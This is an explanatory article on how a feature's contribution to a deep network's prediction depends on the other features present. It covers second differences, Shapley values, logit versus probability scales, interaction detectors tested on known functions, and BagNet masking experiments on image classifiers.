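# Evidence that a feature's contribution to a deep network depends on the other features present

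## What it means for a feature's contribution to depend on other features

Feature attribution explains a machine-learning model's output by scoring the features of its input. A feature is any unit of the input that someone can keep or remove, such as a pixel, an image patch or a word. An attribution method gives each feature a number for its contribution to one prediction, such as that a photograph shows a bicycle. The scores usually appear as a heatmap over the picture, or as words in stronger and weaker colours.

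A single number can fully describe a feature's contribution only if the feature has the same effect whatever else is present. In deep networks, the effect often depends on the other features. A wheel counts more towards "bicycle" when a frame is also visible, since a wheel by itself could belong to a pram or a cart. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built networks that simply add up the evidence from separate image patches, which makes their decisions easy to trace. In their bicycle example, such a model would treat five loose wheels and nothing else as better evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photo of a bicycle, because the frame and saddle do not change how much each wheel adds. They noted that in ordinary deep networks, the effect of any part of the input on an internal unit depends on the state of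 many other parts.

A word's contribution can depend on the other words in the sentence. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, compared two networks on the sentence "this movie was not bad". A pretrained language model, DistilBERT, rated it positive with 98.2% confidence, and the pair "not" and "bad" raised the rating even though "bad" alone is a negative word. A smaller network that they trained from scratch rated the sentence negative with 97.6% confidence. It had mostly learned negative pairings, such as "movie" with "bad".

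### Masked outputs and the second difference

To measure such effects, researchers need to find out what a network would output if part of its input were missing. An image classifier needs a value for every pixel, so they replace the missing pixels with a baseline, such as grey, black, a blur, or a sample from other data. The masked output v(S) is the network's output when only the features in the set S keep their real values and the baseline fills the rest. With everything masked, the output is v(none). *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) treats 26 existing explanation methods as forms of simulated removal. The methods differ in how they remove features, which behaviour of the model they explain, and how they summarise each feature's influence.

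A feature's contribution in context is the change in output, v(S with i) − v(S), when feature i is added to a set S of other features, called the context. A function is additive if every feature's contribution is the same in every context, so that v(S) equals v(none) plus one fixed term for each feature in S. An interaction is a departure from additivity, the amount by which one feature's contribution changes when another feature is added to the context. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) defines it similarly, as the extent to which one input's influence on the output depends on another input.

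Suppose a network's score for "bicycle" is 0 with everything masked, 1 with only the wheel visible, 2 with only the frame, and 5 with both. The wheel adds 1 on its own. When the frame is already there it adds 5 − 2 = 3. The interaction is the gap between those two contributions:

(v(both) − v(frame)) − (v(wheel) − v(none)) = v(both) − v(wheel) − v(frame) + v(none)

This is the second difference, and here it equals 5 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 2. Swapping the wheel and the frame leaves the formula unchanged, so each changes the other's contribution by the same amount. A positive value means synergy, where the two features together add more than the sum of what each adds alone.

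In another network, the scores are 0, 3, 3 and 4. The wheel adds 3 alone but only 1 when the frame is present, so the second difference is 4 − 3 − 3 + 0 = −2. The two parts are redundant, because either is nearly enough to identify the bicycle and the other adds little.

Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, pointed out that a negative interaction can come from either an OR rule or an AND rule. Under an OR rule, the output is 1 when at least one of two features is on. If both are on in the input and off in the baseline, the masked outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 1, and the second difference is −1. Under an AND rule, the output is 1 only when both features are on. If only the first is on in the input and only the second is on in the baseline, the masked outputs are 0, 1, 0 and 0, and the second difference is again −1. In the OR case the two features substitute for each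 other, while in the AND case the second feature's real value cancels the first one's effect.

An interaction also depends on the baseline, which sets the values features take when they are removed. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Sarpong and Commey use the function x₁ × x₂ at the input (1, 1) as a running example. With a baseline of (0, 0), neither feature changes the output alone, but together they raise it to 1, so the second difference is 1. With a baseline of (1, 0), removing the first feature leaves it at 1, so the second difference is 0 even though the function and input are the same.

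### The Shapley value

With many features there are many contexts, and a method that reports one number has to summarise them somehow. The best-known summary is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the payoff of a cooperative game among its players. It is a feature's contribution averaged over all orders in which the features could be added. For d features,

φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ) × ( v(S with i) − v(S) )

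where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the members of S come before i. With three features, the empty context has weight 1/3, each of the two one-feature contexts has weight 1/6, and the context with both other features has weight 1/3.

Two features can be added in only two orders, so the wheel's Shapley value is the average of what it contributes alone and what it contributes when the frame is already present. The table compares the two networks with an additive one.

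| Network | v(none) | v(wheel) | v(frame) | v(both) | Wheel adds alone | Wheel adds with frame | Second difference | Wheel's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synergy | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 | +2 | 2 |
| Redundancy | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| Additive | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The wheel scores 2 in all three networks, although the frame triples the wheel's effect in the synergy network, removes two thirds of it in the redundancy network, and doesn't change it in the additive network. Adding the frame's score to the explanation doesn't help much. The frame scores 3 in both the synergy and additive networks, so those two networks have identical explanations.

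This also happens in models trained on real data. Oh trained models from six families on eight tabular datasets and sorted features into categories by comparing each feature's effect alone with its effect in context. In 45% to 57% of feature pairs with nearly identical scores from SHAP, a method based on the Shapley value, the two features fell into different categories. The percentages depend on the thresholds that separate the categories, and the result may not hold for image networks, but in these models it was clearly common for features with nearly equal scores to behave differently.

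### More than two features

The second difference can also be computed with a set T of other features visible, as v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T). The number of features in T is the context size. It matters because the interaction between two features can itself depend on which others are visible. For example, suppose a score is 1 when a wheel, a frame and a saddle are all visible and 0 otherwise. The second difference for the wheel and frame is then 0 when the saddle is masked and 1 when it is visible. An experimenter who tested the pair only against a blank background would miss the interaction.

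Here three features act jointly, so the interaction order, the number of features that take part, is three. One way to isolate such an effect is the Harsanyi dividend, the part of the output that appears only when every feature in a given set is present. For one feature, it is v(i) − v(none). For a pair, it is the second difference with everything else masked. For a larger set, it is the output with only that set present, minus v(none) and the dividends of all smaller nonempty sets inside it. In the wheel, frame and saddle example, the dividend is 0 for every pair and 1 for the triple.

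*Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (Tsang, Cheng and Liu, 2017) defines interaction without masking. A set of variables interacts if the function cannot be written as a sum of pieces that each leave out at least one member of the set. In x₁x₂ + sin(x₂ + x₃ + x₄), variables 1 and 2 interact, and so do variables 2, 3 and 4 as a triple. A triple can interact in this sense only if each pair inside it does too. The saddle example is consistent with this, because its pairs do interact, though not on a blank background.

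### Five attribution methods

Most of the experiments on interactions bear on a handful of methods.

The gradient method scores a pixel by the derivative of the class score with respect to that pixel, which is the rate at which the score changes when the pixel changes slightly. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) describes the 2013 version by Simonyan and colleagues as a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates the network near one image as a weighted sum of pixels plus a constant.

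Occlusion covers a region of the input and records how the output changes. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square over photographs and mapped the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made "tennis ball" the most probable label. The equivalent method for text removes one word at a time and is often called leave-one-out.

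Integrated gradients was a response to a weakness of plain gradients. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is the whole reason the output is 1. Their method follows a straight line from a baseline x′ to the real input x and accumulates the gradient along the way:

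IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice, 20 to 300 points along the line usually suffice. The scores satisfy completeness: they sum to the output minus the baseline output.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents LIME, which masks many random combinations of features, runs the model on each, and fits a linear function to the results. The fit gives more weight to versions closer to the original input. For images, the features are superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and LIME masks a superpixel by turning it grey.

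*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses Shapley values as the scores. SHAP normally defines a masked output as the model's average output given the features that remain. The number of contexts doubles with every added feature, so practical versions approximate the Shapley values. KernelSHAP approximates them with a weighted linear fit like LIME's. Lundberg and Lee chose the weights so that a fit over all masks returns the exact Shapley values.

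Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, who developed one of these methods, acknowledged in their conclusion that "we have not addressed the interactions between the input features".

### What "additive" promises

Lundberg and Lee put LIME, SHAP and several other methods into one class, additive feature attribution. Every method in the class explains a prediction with a function of the form

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_M z_M

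where zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is masked. The name is easy to misread as a claim that the network itself is additive. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives the more modest reading: the scores sum to a specific value, such as the model's prediction. That is one equation about one output. A much stronger claim would be that g predicts v(S) for every set S, which is 2^M equations, and it holds only if the masked outputs are additive.

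The synergy network, with its outputs of 0, 1, 2 and 5, shows how the two claims differ. SHAP gives the wheel a score of 2 and the frame a score of 3, which sum to 5, the network's output when both are present. But if the scores are used to predict the outputs for the other masks, they give 2 for the wheel alone, where the network outputs 1, and 3 for the frame alone, where it outputs 2. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure*, a 2024 paper on language and speech models, describes the Shapley residual, a measure of this kind of mismatch that Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2021. Calculating the residual exactly takes a lot of computation when the outputs have many dimensions.

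Integrated gradients also guarantees only that the contributions add up to the difference between the outputs for the full input and the baseline, a property called completeness. LIME comes closer to predicting the output for every subset of features, because it fits a linear function to many masked outputs at once, but the fit doesn't have to be exact for any of them. With equal weight on all four masks, the best linear fit to the synergy network predicts −0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 4.5, each off by 0.5, a quarter of the interaction. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that there may be no faithful linear explanation if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, and suggested reporting the quality of the fit to users.

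Occlusion scores need not add up to the effect of masking the features together. In the synergy network, the wheel scores 5 − 2 = 3 and the frame scores 5 − 1 = 4, for a total of 7, but masking both lowers the output by only 5. In the redundancy network, each scores 1, but masking both lowers the output by 4. In each network, the total differs from the effect of masking both by exactly the second difference. The gradient's weighted sum holds for small changes around the input, but replacing a whole patch with grey is rarely a small change.

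### Why deep networks produce interactions

A network made only of weighted sums would be additive, however many layers it had. Interactions come from the nonlinear step inside each unit, called the activation function. A typical unit adds up its weighted inputs and applies a ReLU, which passes the sum on if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise outputs zero.

Let wheel and frame each equal 1 when that part is visible and 0 when it is masked, and let a hidden unit compute max(0, wheel + frame − 1). The unit outputs 1 when both parts are visible and 0 otherwise. A network that computes wheel + 2 × frame + 2 × unit then outputs 0 with neither part visible, 1 with only the wheel, 2 with only the frame and 5 with both, as in the synergy example. A network that computes 3 × wheel + 3 × frame − 2 × unit outputs 0, 3, 3 and 4 for the same inputs, as in the redundancy example. In each network, the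 hidden unit produces the whole interaction, and the sign of its outgoing weight determines whether that interaction is synergy or redundancy.

Tsang and colleagues proved that features in a feedforward network can interact only if their paths meet at a common hidden unit before the output. Otherwise, their contributions are simply added in the final weighted sum. In an image network, a first-layer unit receives only a small square of pixels, 7 by 7 in the network that Zeiler and Fergus studied, so no unit there receives input from both a wheel and a saddle at opposite ends of a photo. Units in later layers combine the outputs of earlier ones and so cover larger areas, which allows more paths to meet. Brendel and Bethge limited this growth in their networks by restricting each final feature to a patch at most 33 pixels across, and they averaged the evidence from all patches. As a result,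 changes to parts of the image that lie further apart than the patch size have exactly additive effects on the class scores.

A shared unit does not guarantee an interaction. If the unit's total input stays above the threshold under all four masks, the unit acts as a weighted sum and the second difference is zero. But nearly all weights in a trained network are nonzero, and Tsang and colleagues remarked that, judging by connections alone, every feature interacts with every other. A deep network is therefore almost certain to contain some interactions, but finding out how large they are takes experiments.

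### Logits and probabilities

Whether features interact also depends on which output one measures. A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, which can be any number, and then converts the logits to probabilities between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no question, the conversion is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the logit. This curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends, so features that don't interact in their effect on the logit can still interact in their effect on the probability.

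Suppose the wheel and the frame each add exactly 2 to the logit in every context. If the baseline logit is −4, the probability is 0.018 with both masked, 0.119 with only one visible and 0.5 with both visible. The wheel adds 0.10 to the probability alone and 0.38 next to the frame, which looks like synergy. If the baseline logit is 0, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.881 and 0.982. The wheel then adds 0.38 alone and 0.10 next to the frame, so the two features look redundant, although their contributions to the logit are still additive.

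Statisticians have long dealt with this in logistic regression, a simple model that is linear in the log odds but not in the probability, as *Deciphering interactions in logistic regression*, a tutorial from UCLA's statistical consulting group, explains. It follows from the formulas in Norton, Wang and Ai's *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models* that two variables with coefficients β₁ and β₂ and no interaction term still have an interaction of β₁β₂ × p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) in the probability p. If both coefficients are positive, this interaction is positive when p is below one half and negative when p is above it. Norton and colleagues cite a review of 72 economics articles from 1980 to 2000 that used interaction terms in nonlinear models, none of which interpreted the coefficient correctly.

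The original papers on attribution use different scales for a model's output. The LIME and integrated gradients papers treat the output as a probability, and Zeiler and Fergus mapped probabilities, whereas Brendel and Bethge worked with logits. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) recommends explaining logits where possible, on the grounds that probabilities are inherently non-additive. However, the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes in its discussion of LIME that a change in the logit is further removed from the model's final decision than a change in the probability.

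The choice between log-odds and probability matters most for confident predictions. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) gives a case in which removing one of two redundant cues lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, a large loss of evidence, but lowers the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. Delaunay ran KernelSHAP on both scales for language models that return probabilities over a fixed set of answers. On rules planted in the input, the log-odds version recovered redundant, OR-type interactions more reliably when the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, but was worse at recovering AND-type ones. On natural text, it had no consistent benefit.

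## Tests on functions whose interactions are known

The interactions in a trained network are not known in advance, so a detection method is hard to check on real data. Researchers therefore start by testing it on functions they wrote themselves. If the data come from x₁ + x₂ + 5x₃x₄, features 3 and 4 interact and no other pair does. If the method reports anything else, there is an error somewhere.

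In most of these tests, researchers generate examples from the function, train a model on them and then search the model for interactions. The error may therefore lie in the model, which may have learned a somewhat different function. Gao and Sun (2026) note in *Beyond Interaction Scores* that a fitted model has some interaction on nearly every pair of features, even when the data have none, because it also fits noise. Explaining the model's outputs requires knowing about such an interaction, but it would mislead someone who wants to learn about the data.

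Researchers can separate the two kinds of error by skipping the training and applying the method to the true function. *SAILS* (2026) does this in its simulations, using what it calls an "oracle predictor". Any remaining error comes from the method or from the sample of data.

### Reading interactions from the weights

Tsang and colleagues proved that features can interact only through a shared hidden unit, and their method, Neural Interaction Detection, relies on this result. It trains a network, then scores each pair of features at every unit in the first hidden layer. The score is the smaller of the two features' weights into the unit, ignoring signs, multiplied by an upper bound on how much the unit can affect the output. The pair's total score is the sum over all units.

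Suppose a unit has a weight of 2 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂, and a change of 1 in the unit can change the output by at most 3. The pair's score is then 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. Raising the first weight to 10 would leave the score unchanged. The score uses the smaller weight because a unit with zero weight on one feature cannot make it interact with another. A calculation for a ReLU unit with two inputs between −1 and 1 and a threshold of zero supports this choice, since the size of the x₁x₂ term in the unit's best quadratic approximation is always 0.6 to 0.75 times the smaller weight.

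The test suite has ten functions of ten features each. One of them is

sinh(x₁ + x₂) + arccos(tanh(x₃ + x₅ + x₇)) + cos(x₄ + x₅) + sec(x₇x₉)

Features 1 and 2 interact here, as do 4 and 5, 7 and 9, and the triple 3, 5 and 7. That makes 6 interacting pairs out of 45. A method's score is its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen interacting pair above a randomly chosen non-interacting one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

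Tsang and colleagues tried an ordinary network and one with an extra small network for each feature, which could absorb that feature's separate effect. The main baseline was Additive Groves, an older method that compares regression trees with and without a given interaction.

| Function | Additive Groves | Ordinary network | With one-feature networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| F2 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
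| F4 | 0.999 | 0.85 | 0.996 |
| F6 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Average of all ten | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The differences between the two networks show how far a model can depart from the function that generated its data. In F2 and F4, some features have effects of their own, and the ordinary network represented these partly as interactions that the functions do not contain. In F6, by contrast, features 8, 9 and 10 do interact, through √(x₈² + x₉² + x₁₀²), but the second network learned a sum of three separate parabolas that comes close to the same values. The detector gave pairs of these features low scores, which are wrong for the function but may describe the network fairly.

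The method also sometimes reports three overlapping pairs, as in x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃, as a single interaction among all three features. Correlated features can cause it to miss interactions or report false ones. It detects only interactions among features that meet at the same first-layer unit, so it would not carry over directly to an image network, where such a unit receives a small square of pixels.

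A ranking also doesn't show where the true interactions end and the false ones begin. *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* (2024) presents DIAMOND, a method that adds dummy features that imitate the correlations among the real ones but carry no extra information about the outcome. DIAMOND uses the interactions that involve dummies to estimate how many of the listed pairs are false. Gao and Sun's method, LENS, trains two models on separate data and keeps a pair only if the second model reproduces the first one's interaction at a meaningful strength. On the same ten functions, LENS recovered 91% of the interactions large enough to matter, with no false pairs, while DIAMOND recovered 45%.

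On French motor insurance data, the second model reproduced 78% of the interaction between a vehicle's age and its brand, but only 3% of the interaction between age and region, the fifth strongest in the first model. LENS can miss an interaction that depends on a third feature, because it averages each pair's effect over the values of the other features. In x₈x₉x₁₀, for example, the interaction between x₈ and x₉ averages to zero if x₁₀ is positive as often and as strongly as it is negative.

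### Interactions that keep their sign

In *Can I Trust You More?* (2018), Tsang, Sun and colleagues extended the weight-reading method to any model. Their system, Mahé, makes many altered versions of one input, records the model's output for each, and trains a small network to imitate those outputs. It then looks for interactions in the small network.

They wanted to know whether an interaction found in one input would behave the same way in others. Their example of context-dependent structure is a round yellow object, which may be the sun or the moon depending on whether the sky around it is bright or dark. They call the interaction between "not" and "bad" context-free because the pair nearly always pushes a sentence's rating up. The contribution of "bad" still depends on whether "not" is present, but the sign of the interaction stays the same from sentence to sentence.

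Mahé was tested on four functions, such as 10x₁x₂x₃ plus seven separate terms, and then applied to trained networks. In an English-to-French translation model, the output of interest was *cet*, the form of "this" or "that" that French uses before masculine nouns beginning with a vowel sound. For eight English word pairs, including "this event" and "this article", the interaction between the two words favoured *cet* in every sentence where it was detected. Retraining the model on variations of a single sentence to reverse the interaction also reversed it in at least 93% of the other sentences, which suggests that the model handles a word pair in much the same way wherever it occurs.

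Mahé also gave an early indication that interactions matter in an image network. For each of several models, the team compared a LIME-style linear fit with one that included the detected interactions, testing both on altered inputs that had not been used for fitting. Including the interactions reduced the mean squared error from 0.101 to 0.024 for a sentiment model and from 0.25 to 0.16 for ResNet152, an image classifier. The ResNet152 figures varied widely, and both averages leave out inputs with no detected interaction, which were at most a fifth of those tested. The team also cautioned that the detected interactions are not guaranteed to be the correct ones.

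### Testing a pair in two contexts

With 40 features, each pair has 2³⁸ possible contexts, about 275 billion. *How does This Interaction Affect Me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) proposed testing just two of them. Its system, Archipelago, computes a pair's second difference once with all other features at their real values and once with all of them at the baseline. It squares the two results and averages them, so synergy in one context cannot cancel redundancy in the other. This would detect the wheel, frame and saddle rule from earlier, because the saddle is visible in the first context.

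The team compared interaction detectors on four functions of 40 features. The first was built mainly from products of pairs. The other three contained AND rules, which output 1 if every feature in the rule has the required value and −1 otherwise. Some of these rules covered 20 features. Archipelago's detector had an AUC of 1.0 on all four functions. Neural Interaction Detection scored 0.94 on the first but only 0.54 to 0.56 on the others, where guessing would score 0.5. Integrated Hessians, which relies on second derivatives, scored 1.0 on the first function and does not apply to the others.

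The AND rules are very hard to detect for any method that relies on random samples. Two features in a 20-feature rule interact only when the other 18 all have the required values, which happens in one of every 262,144 random contexts. The all-real or all-baseline context satisfies that condition. But the team chose these functions to suit those two contexts, so the perfect scores show that the detector works as designed and provide little evidence of how often such rules occur in trained networks.

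Testing in only two contexts can also miss an interaction. Suppose a bicycle score requires a visible wheel, frame and saddle, and a masked pram hood. The wheel and frame show no interaction when everything else is visible, because the hood is visible, or when everything else is masked, because the saddle is masked. They do interact when the saddle is visible and the hood is masked. Archipelago assumes that interactions among more than three features never require such a mixture of real and baseline values.

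The team tested that assumption by adding more contexts at random and tracking the strongest pairs in the language model BERT and in ResNet152. The list changed a great deal between the first context and the second, but settled quickly from the third on. So in both networks, which pairs looked strongest depended heavily on whether the rest of the input was visible.

### How each feature acts

Detectors like these give the strength of an interaction, and sometimes its sign. Oh, in the August 2026 study that compared features with nearly equal SHAP scores, asked what the rest of the input does to a feature's effect. The method evaluates the model in four "hybrid states", which mix the input under study with a row of training data that serves as the baseline:

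- v(all), the real input
- v(all but i), with only feature i replaced
- v(i), with only feature i kept
- v(none), the baseline row

The standalone effect is v(i) − v(none), and the in-context effect is v(all) − v(all but i). The interaction effect is the in-context effect minus the standalone effect, or equivalently the second difference between feature i and the group of all other features. Oh averages each quantity over 100 or 200 baseline rows and then gives the feature one of six labels.

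| Label | Condition | Example for x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Both effects are negligible | A feature the model ignores |
| Standalone | The two effects are about equal | An additive function |
| Amplified | The in-context effect is larger | AND, both inputs on |
| Redundant | The in-context effect is smaller, and the other features alone make up at least half the loss | OR, both inputs on |
| Gated | The in-context effect is smaller, and the other features do not make up the loss | AND, the other input off |
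| Reversed | The two effects have opposite signs | 2x₁ − 3x₁x₂, with x₂ near 1 |

Under these rules, the wheel that scored 2 in all three bicycle networks would count as amplified in the first, redundant in the second and standalone in the third.

The labels "redundant" and "gated" address the problem that OR and AND rules can produce the same negative interaction. In Oh's worked example, each input is on in half the baselines, so the masked outputs are averages. When neither input is fixed, the output averages 0.75 in the OR case, where both inputs are on, and 0.25 in the AND case, where only x₁ is on.

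| | v(both) | v(x₁) | v(x₂) | v(none) | x₁ standalone | x₁ in context | Interaction | x₂ standalone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR, both on | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| AND, x₂ off | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The standalone, in-context and interaction effects of x₁ are identical in the two rows, but the standalone effect of x₂, in the last column, differs. In the OR case, x₂ raises the output by itself and so can substitute for x₁, whereas in the AND case it lowers the output and makes x₁ useless.

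### Results on true functions and fitted models

Oh ran the synthetic tests first on the true functions, then on two kinds of tree ensemble (random forests and XGBoost) and small neural networks, all trained on noisy samples from those functions. On the true functions, the measured pair interactions correlated at 0.99 with the values calculated from the formulas, and pairs that do not interact scored zero.

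On the trained models, 86% to 91% of the top-ranked pairs truly interacted, depending on the model. Methods designed to measure interactions reached 91% to 95%, so Oh does not present the new method as a better detector. The trained models had also learned false interactions. When the true function was additive, the strongest one was about 0.07 standard deviations of the output in random forests and 0.02 in neural networks.

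Oh's labels were better at telling mechanisms apart. They identified 74% of the redundant cases and 76% of the gated ones, while a rule based only on a feature's Shapley value and its pairwise interaction value identified none of either. But Shapley values can provide the same information. When Oh applied the labelling rules to Shapley interaction values together with the summed scores of all the other features, overall accuracy was 0.88 to 0.91, compared with 0.86 to 0.88 for the original method.

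In a medical insurance model built on real data, smoking raised predicted charges by itself, but the interaction effect added about $7,200 for smokers with a body-mass index of 30 or more and subtracted about $8,800 for those below 30. The estimated standalone effect depends heavily on how it is defined. *Beyond feature attribution* (Oh, 2026) reported almost no separate effect of smoking on the same dataset. The August study attributes a near-zero figure from the method's earlier version to a rule that credited a feature only if that feature alone matched the full model's accuracy.

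The 45% to 57% figure for features with nearly equal SHAP values comes from random forests on four real datasets. Oh kept only the 812 of 3,360 cases in which the feature had a clear effect and a confident label. In two wines, for example, alcohol had SHAP values of 0.170 and 0.175 but was labeled standalone in one and amplified in the other.

Across six datasets and six model families, interactions made up 42% to 79% of the measured effect. That measure probably overstates their share, because standalone effects of opposite sign can cancel in it but interactions of opposite sign cannot. All six datasets are tables with at most 226 features, and none of the models is an image network.

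### From test functions to photographs

Known functions can be used to test whether a detector works, but not to measure how common or how large interactions are in networks trained on photographs. In the suite of ten functions, the researchers set the number of interacting pairs when they wrote the formulas. The features are also mostly independent, while neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels, and nobody can write down the true function that maps the pixels to the label "bicycle". The size of the interactions in an image classifier has to be measured on the classifier itself, using real photographs.

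## Masking image parts separately and together

If the parts of a photograph contribute additively to a network's score, masking several of them at once lowers the score by exactly the sum of the drops from masking each one alone. Any difference between the combined drop and that sum is an interaction. In the most direct test of additivity on real photographs, Brendel and Bethge compared the two in several widely used image classifiers. They used their own networks, which are additive by construction, as a comparison.

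### BagNets

These networks, called BagNets, are a variant of ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network that slides small filters over the picture. To keep the patches small, Brendel and Bethge replaced many of the 3-by-3 filters with 1-by-1 filters, which cover a single position. They built versions with patches 9, 17 and 33 pixels across, for photos of 224 by 224 pixels.

For each such patch, a BagNet computes 2,048 features, and a linear classifier turns them into a logit for every class. The network averages these logits across patches to get the logits for the whole image, so only pixels that share a patch can interact.

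BagNets are surprisingly accurate on ImageNet, a benchmark in which networks sort photographs into 1,000 classes. With 33-pixel patches, a BagNet ranked the correct class among its top five for 87.6% of photos. With 17-pixel patches it did so for 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet, the network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. The BagNets' logits also correlated with those of VGG-16, an ordinary 16-layer network, at 0.70 with 9-pixel patches, 0.79 with 17-pixel patches and 0.88 with 33-pixel patches.

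BagNet heatmaps helped to locate the parts of an image that ordinary networks rely on. When Brendel and Bethge masked the 100 small squares that the 17-pixel BagNet scored highest, about 13% of the picture, VGG-16's average probability for its leading class fell to 0.15. Masking the squares that integrated gradients scored highest lowered it only to 0.25, although that method had access to VGG-16 itself. For ResNet-152, a much deeper network, the probability was 0.37 with BagNet's squares masked and 0.58 with those from integrated gradients.

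These results don't prove that ordinary networks add up patches in the same way. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, trained networks to tell whether a line drawing contained a closed outline. The task seems to require following the line all the way around, but a 33-pixel BagNet reached almost 90% accuracy. Its heatmaps showed that it relied on short edges with a loose end, which occurred only in the open outlines. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 99.95%. When the team added distracting lines with short edges, the BagNet failed but the ResNet still did well, so the ResNet evidently did not depend much on the same shortcut.

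### The grid test

To test ordinary networks, Brendel and Bethge divided each image into a grid of squares and picked every second square in every second row. They replaced the picked squares with their own mean colour, first one at a time and then all together. The two quantities to compare are

sum of separate effects = Σᵢ ( v(all) − v(all but i) )

joint effect = v(all) − v(all but the picked squares)

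where v is the logit and i runs over the picked squares. Whatever the size of the squares, the joint mask covers about a quarter of the image, and neighbouring masked squares are one square's width apart. Most objects fill much of the frame, so the mask usually removes a good deal of evidence for the class.

When two squares are picked, the sum of their separate effects minus their joint effect is the second difference, as it was for occlusion scores. When more are picked and features interact only in pairs, it is the sum of the second differences over all picked pairs, so synergy in one pair can cancel redundancy in another.

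The comparison does not measure some interactions. Three quarters of the image stays visible throughout, so if the wheel lies in a picked square and the frame does not, their interaction affects both quantities equally and cancels out. The test also leaves out interactions between touching squares, because they are never masked together.

Brendel and Bethge measured the correlation between the summed effects of masking squares of an image separately and the effect of masking them together, for several networks and square sizes. VGG-16 came close to the perfect correlation of a BagNet, with few interactions between parts more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks showed more interactions. In every network, interactions were much weaker between large, widely spaced squares than between small ones.

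### What a correlation can miss

A correlation measures whether two quantities rise and fall together, not whether they are equal. If the joint effect were always half the sum of the separate effects, the correlation would still be 1. The table gives made-up effects for three images in four networks.

| Network | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect | Correlation | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
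| Additive | 2, 4, 6 | 2, 4, 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Uniform synergy | 2, 4, 6 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Uniform redundancy | 2, 4, 6 | 4, 8, 12 | 1 | 4 |
| Uneven | 2, 4, 6 | 3, 3, 6 | 0.87 | 0.67 |

In the synergy network, the parts depend on each other, as under an AND rule, where losing either of two features does all the damage and losing the other as well does no more. In the redundancy network, the parts can replace each other, so the damage appears mainly when all of them are masked. Both networks have a perfect correlation. The uneven network has a lower correlation, even though its interactions are much smaller than theirs.

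A correlation below 1 proves that there are interactions, at least with this baseline, because an additive network would give exactly 1. The VGG-16 finding means only that the separate effects predict the joint effect up to a constant factor and offset. The slope of the fitted line, or the average gap, would show whether the factor is close to 1.

### Rearranging the parts

BagNets also ignore where in the picture a patch lies. To see whether VGG-16 does too, Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs with a texture-synthesis algorithm, which makes a new image with the same local patterns in different places. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the scrambled images much harder to recognise. The algorithm matches statistics of a network's hidden layers, which may have made the task easier for VGG-16. It does not work for ResNet or DenseNet.

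In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) used a simpler method that works for any network. They cut photos into square tiles and shuffled them. The figures below give accuracy as a share of what each network, or people, achieved on intact images.

| Viewer | 6-by-6 grid, shuffled |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 62% |
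| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 65% |
| People | 76% |

On a coarser 3-by-3 grid, the ResNet-50 with basic training kept 83%. It clearly requires image regions larger than the finer grid's 37-pixel tiles, but not necessarily interactions between distant parts. A 33-pixel window fits inside a 37-pixel tile in only about 2% of positions, so cutting the image into such tiles would spoil nearly all the patches that even a BagNet uses.

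Scrambling an image's patches tests additivity only indirectly. A network could add up its patches but give a patch of sky more weight at the top than at the bottom, so scrambling would change its output even though the patches don't interact. A network could also ignore position but have an output that depends on both a wheel and a frame being present, and scrambling wouldn't reveal that interaction.

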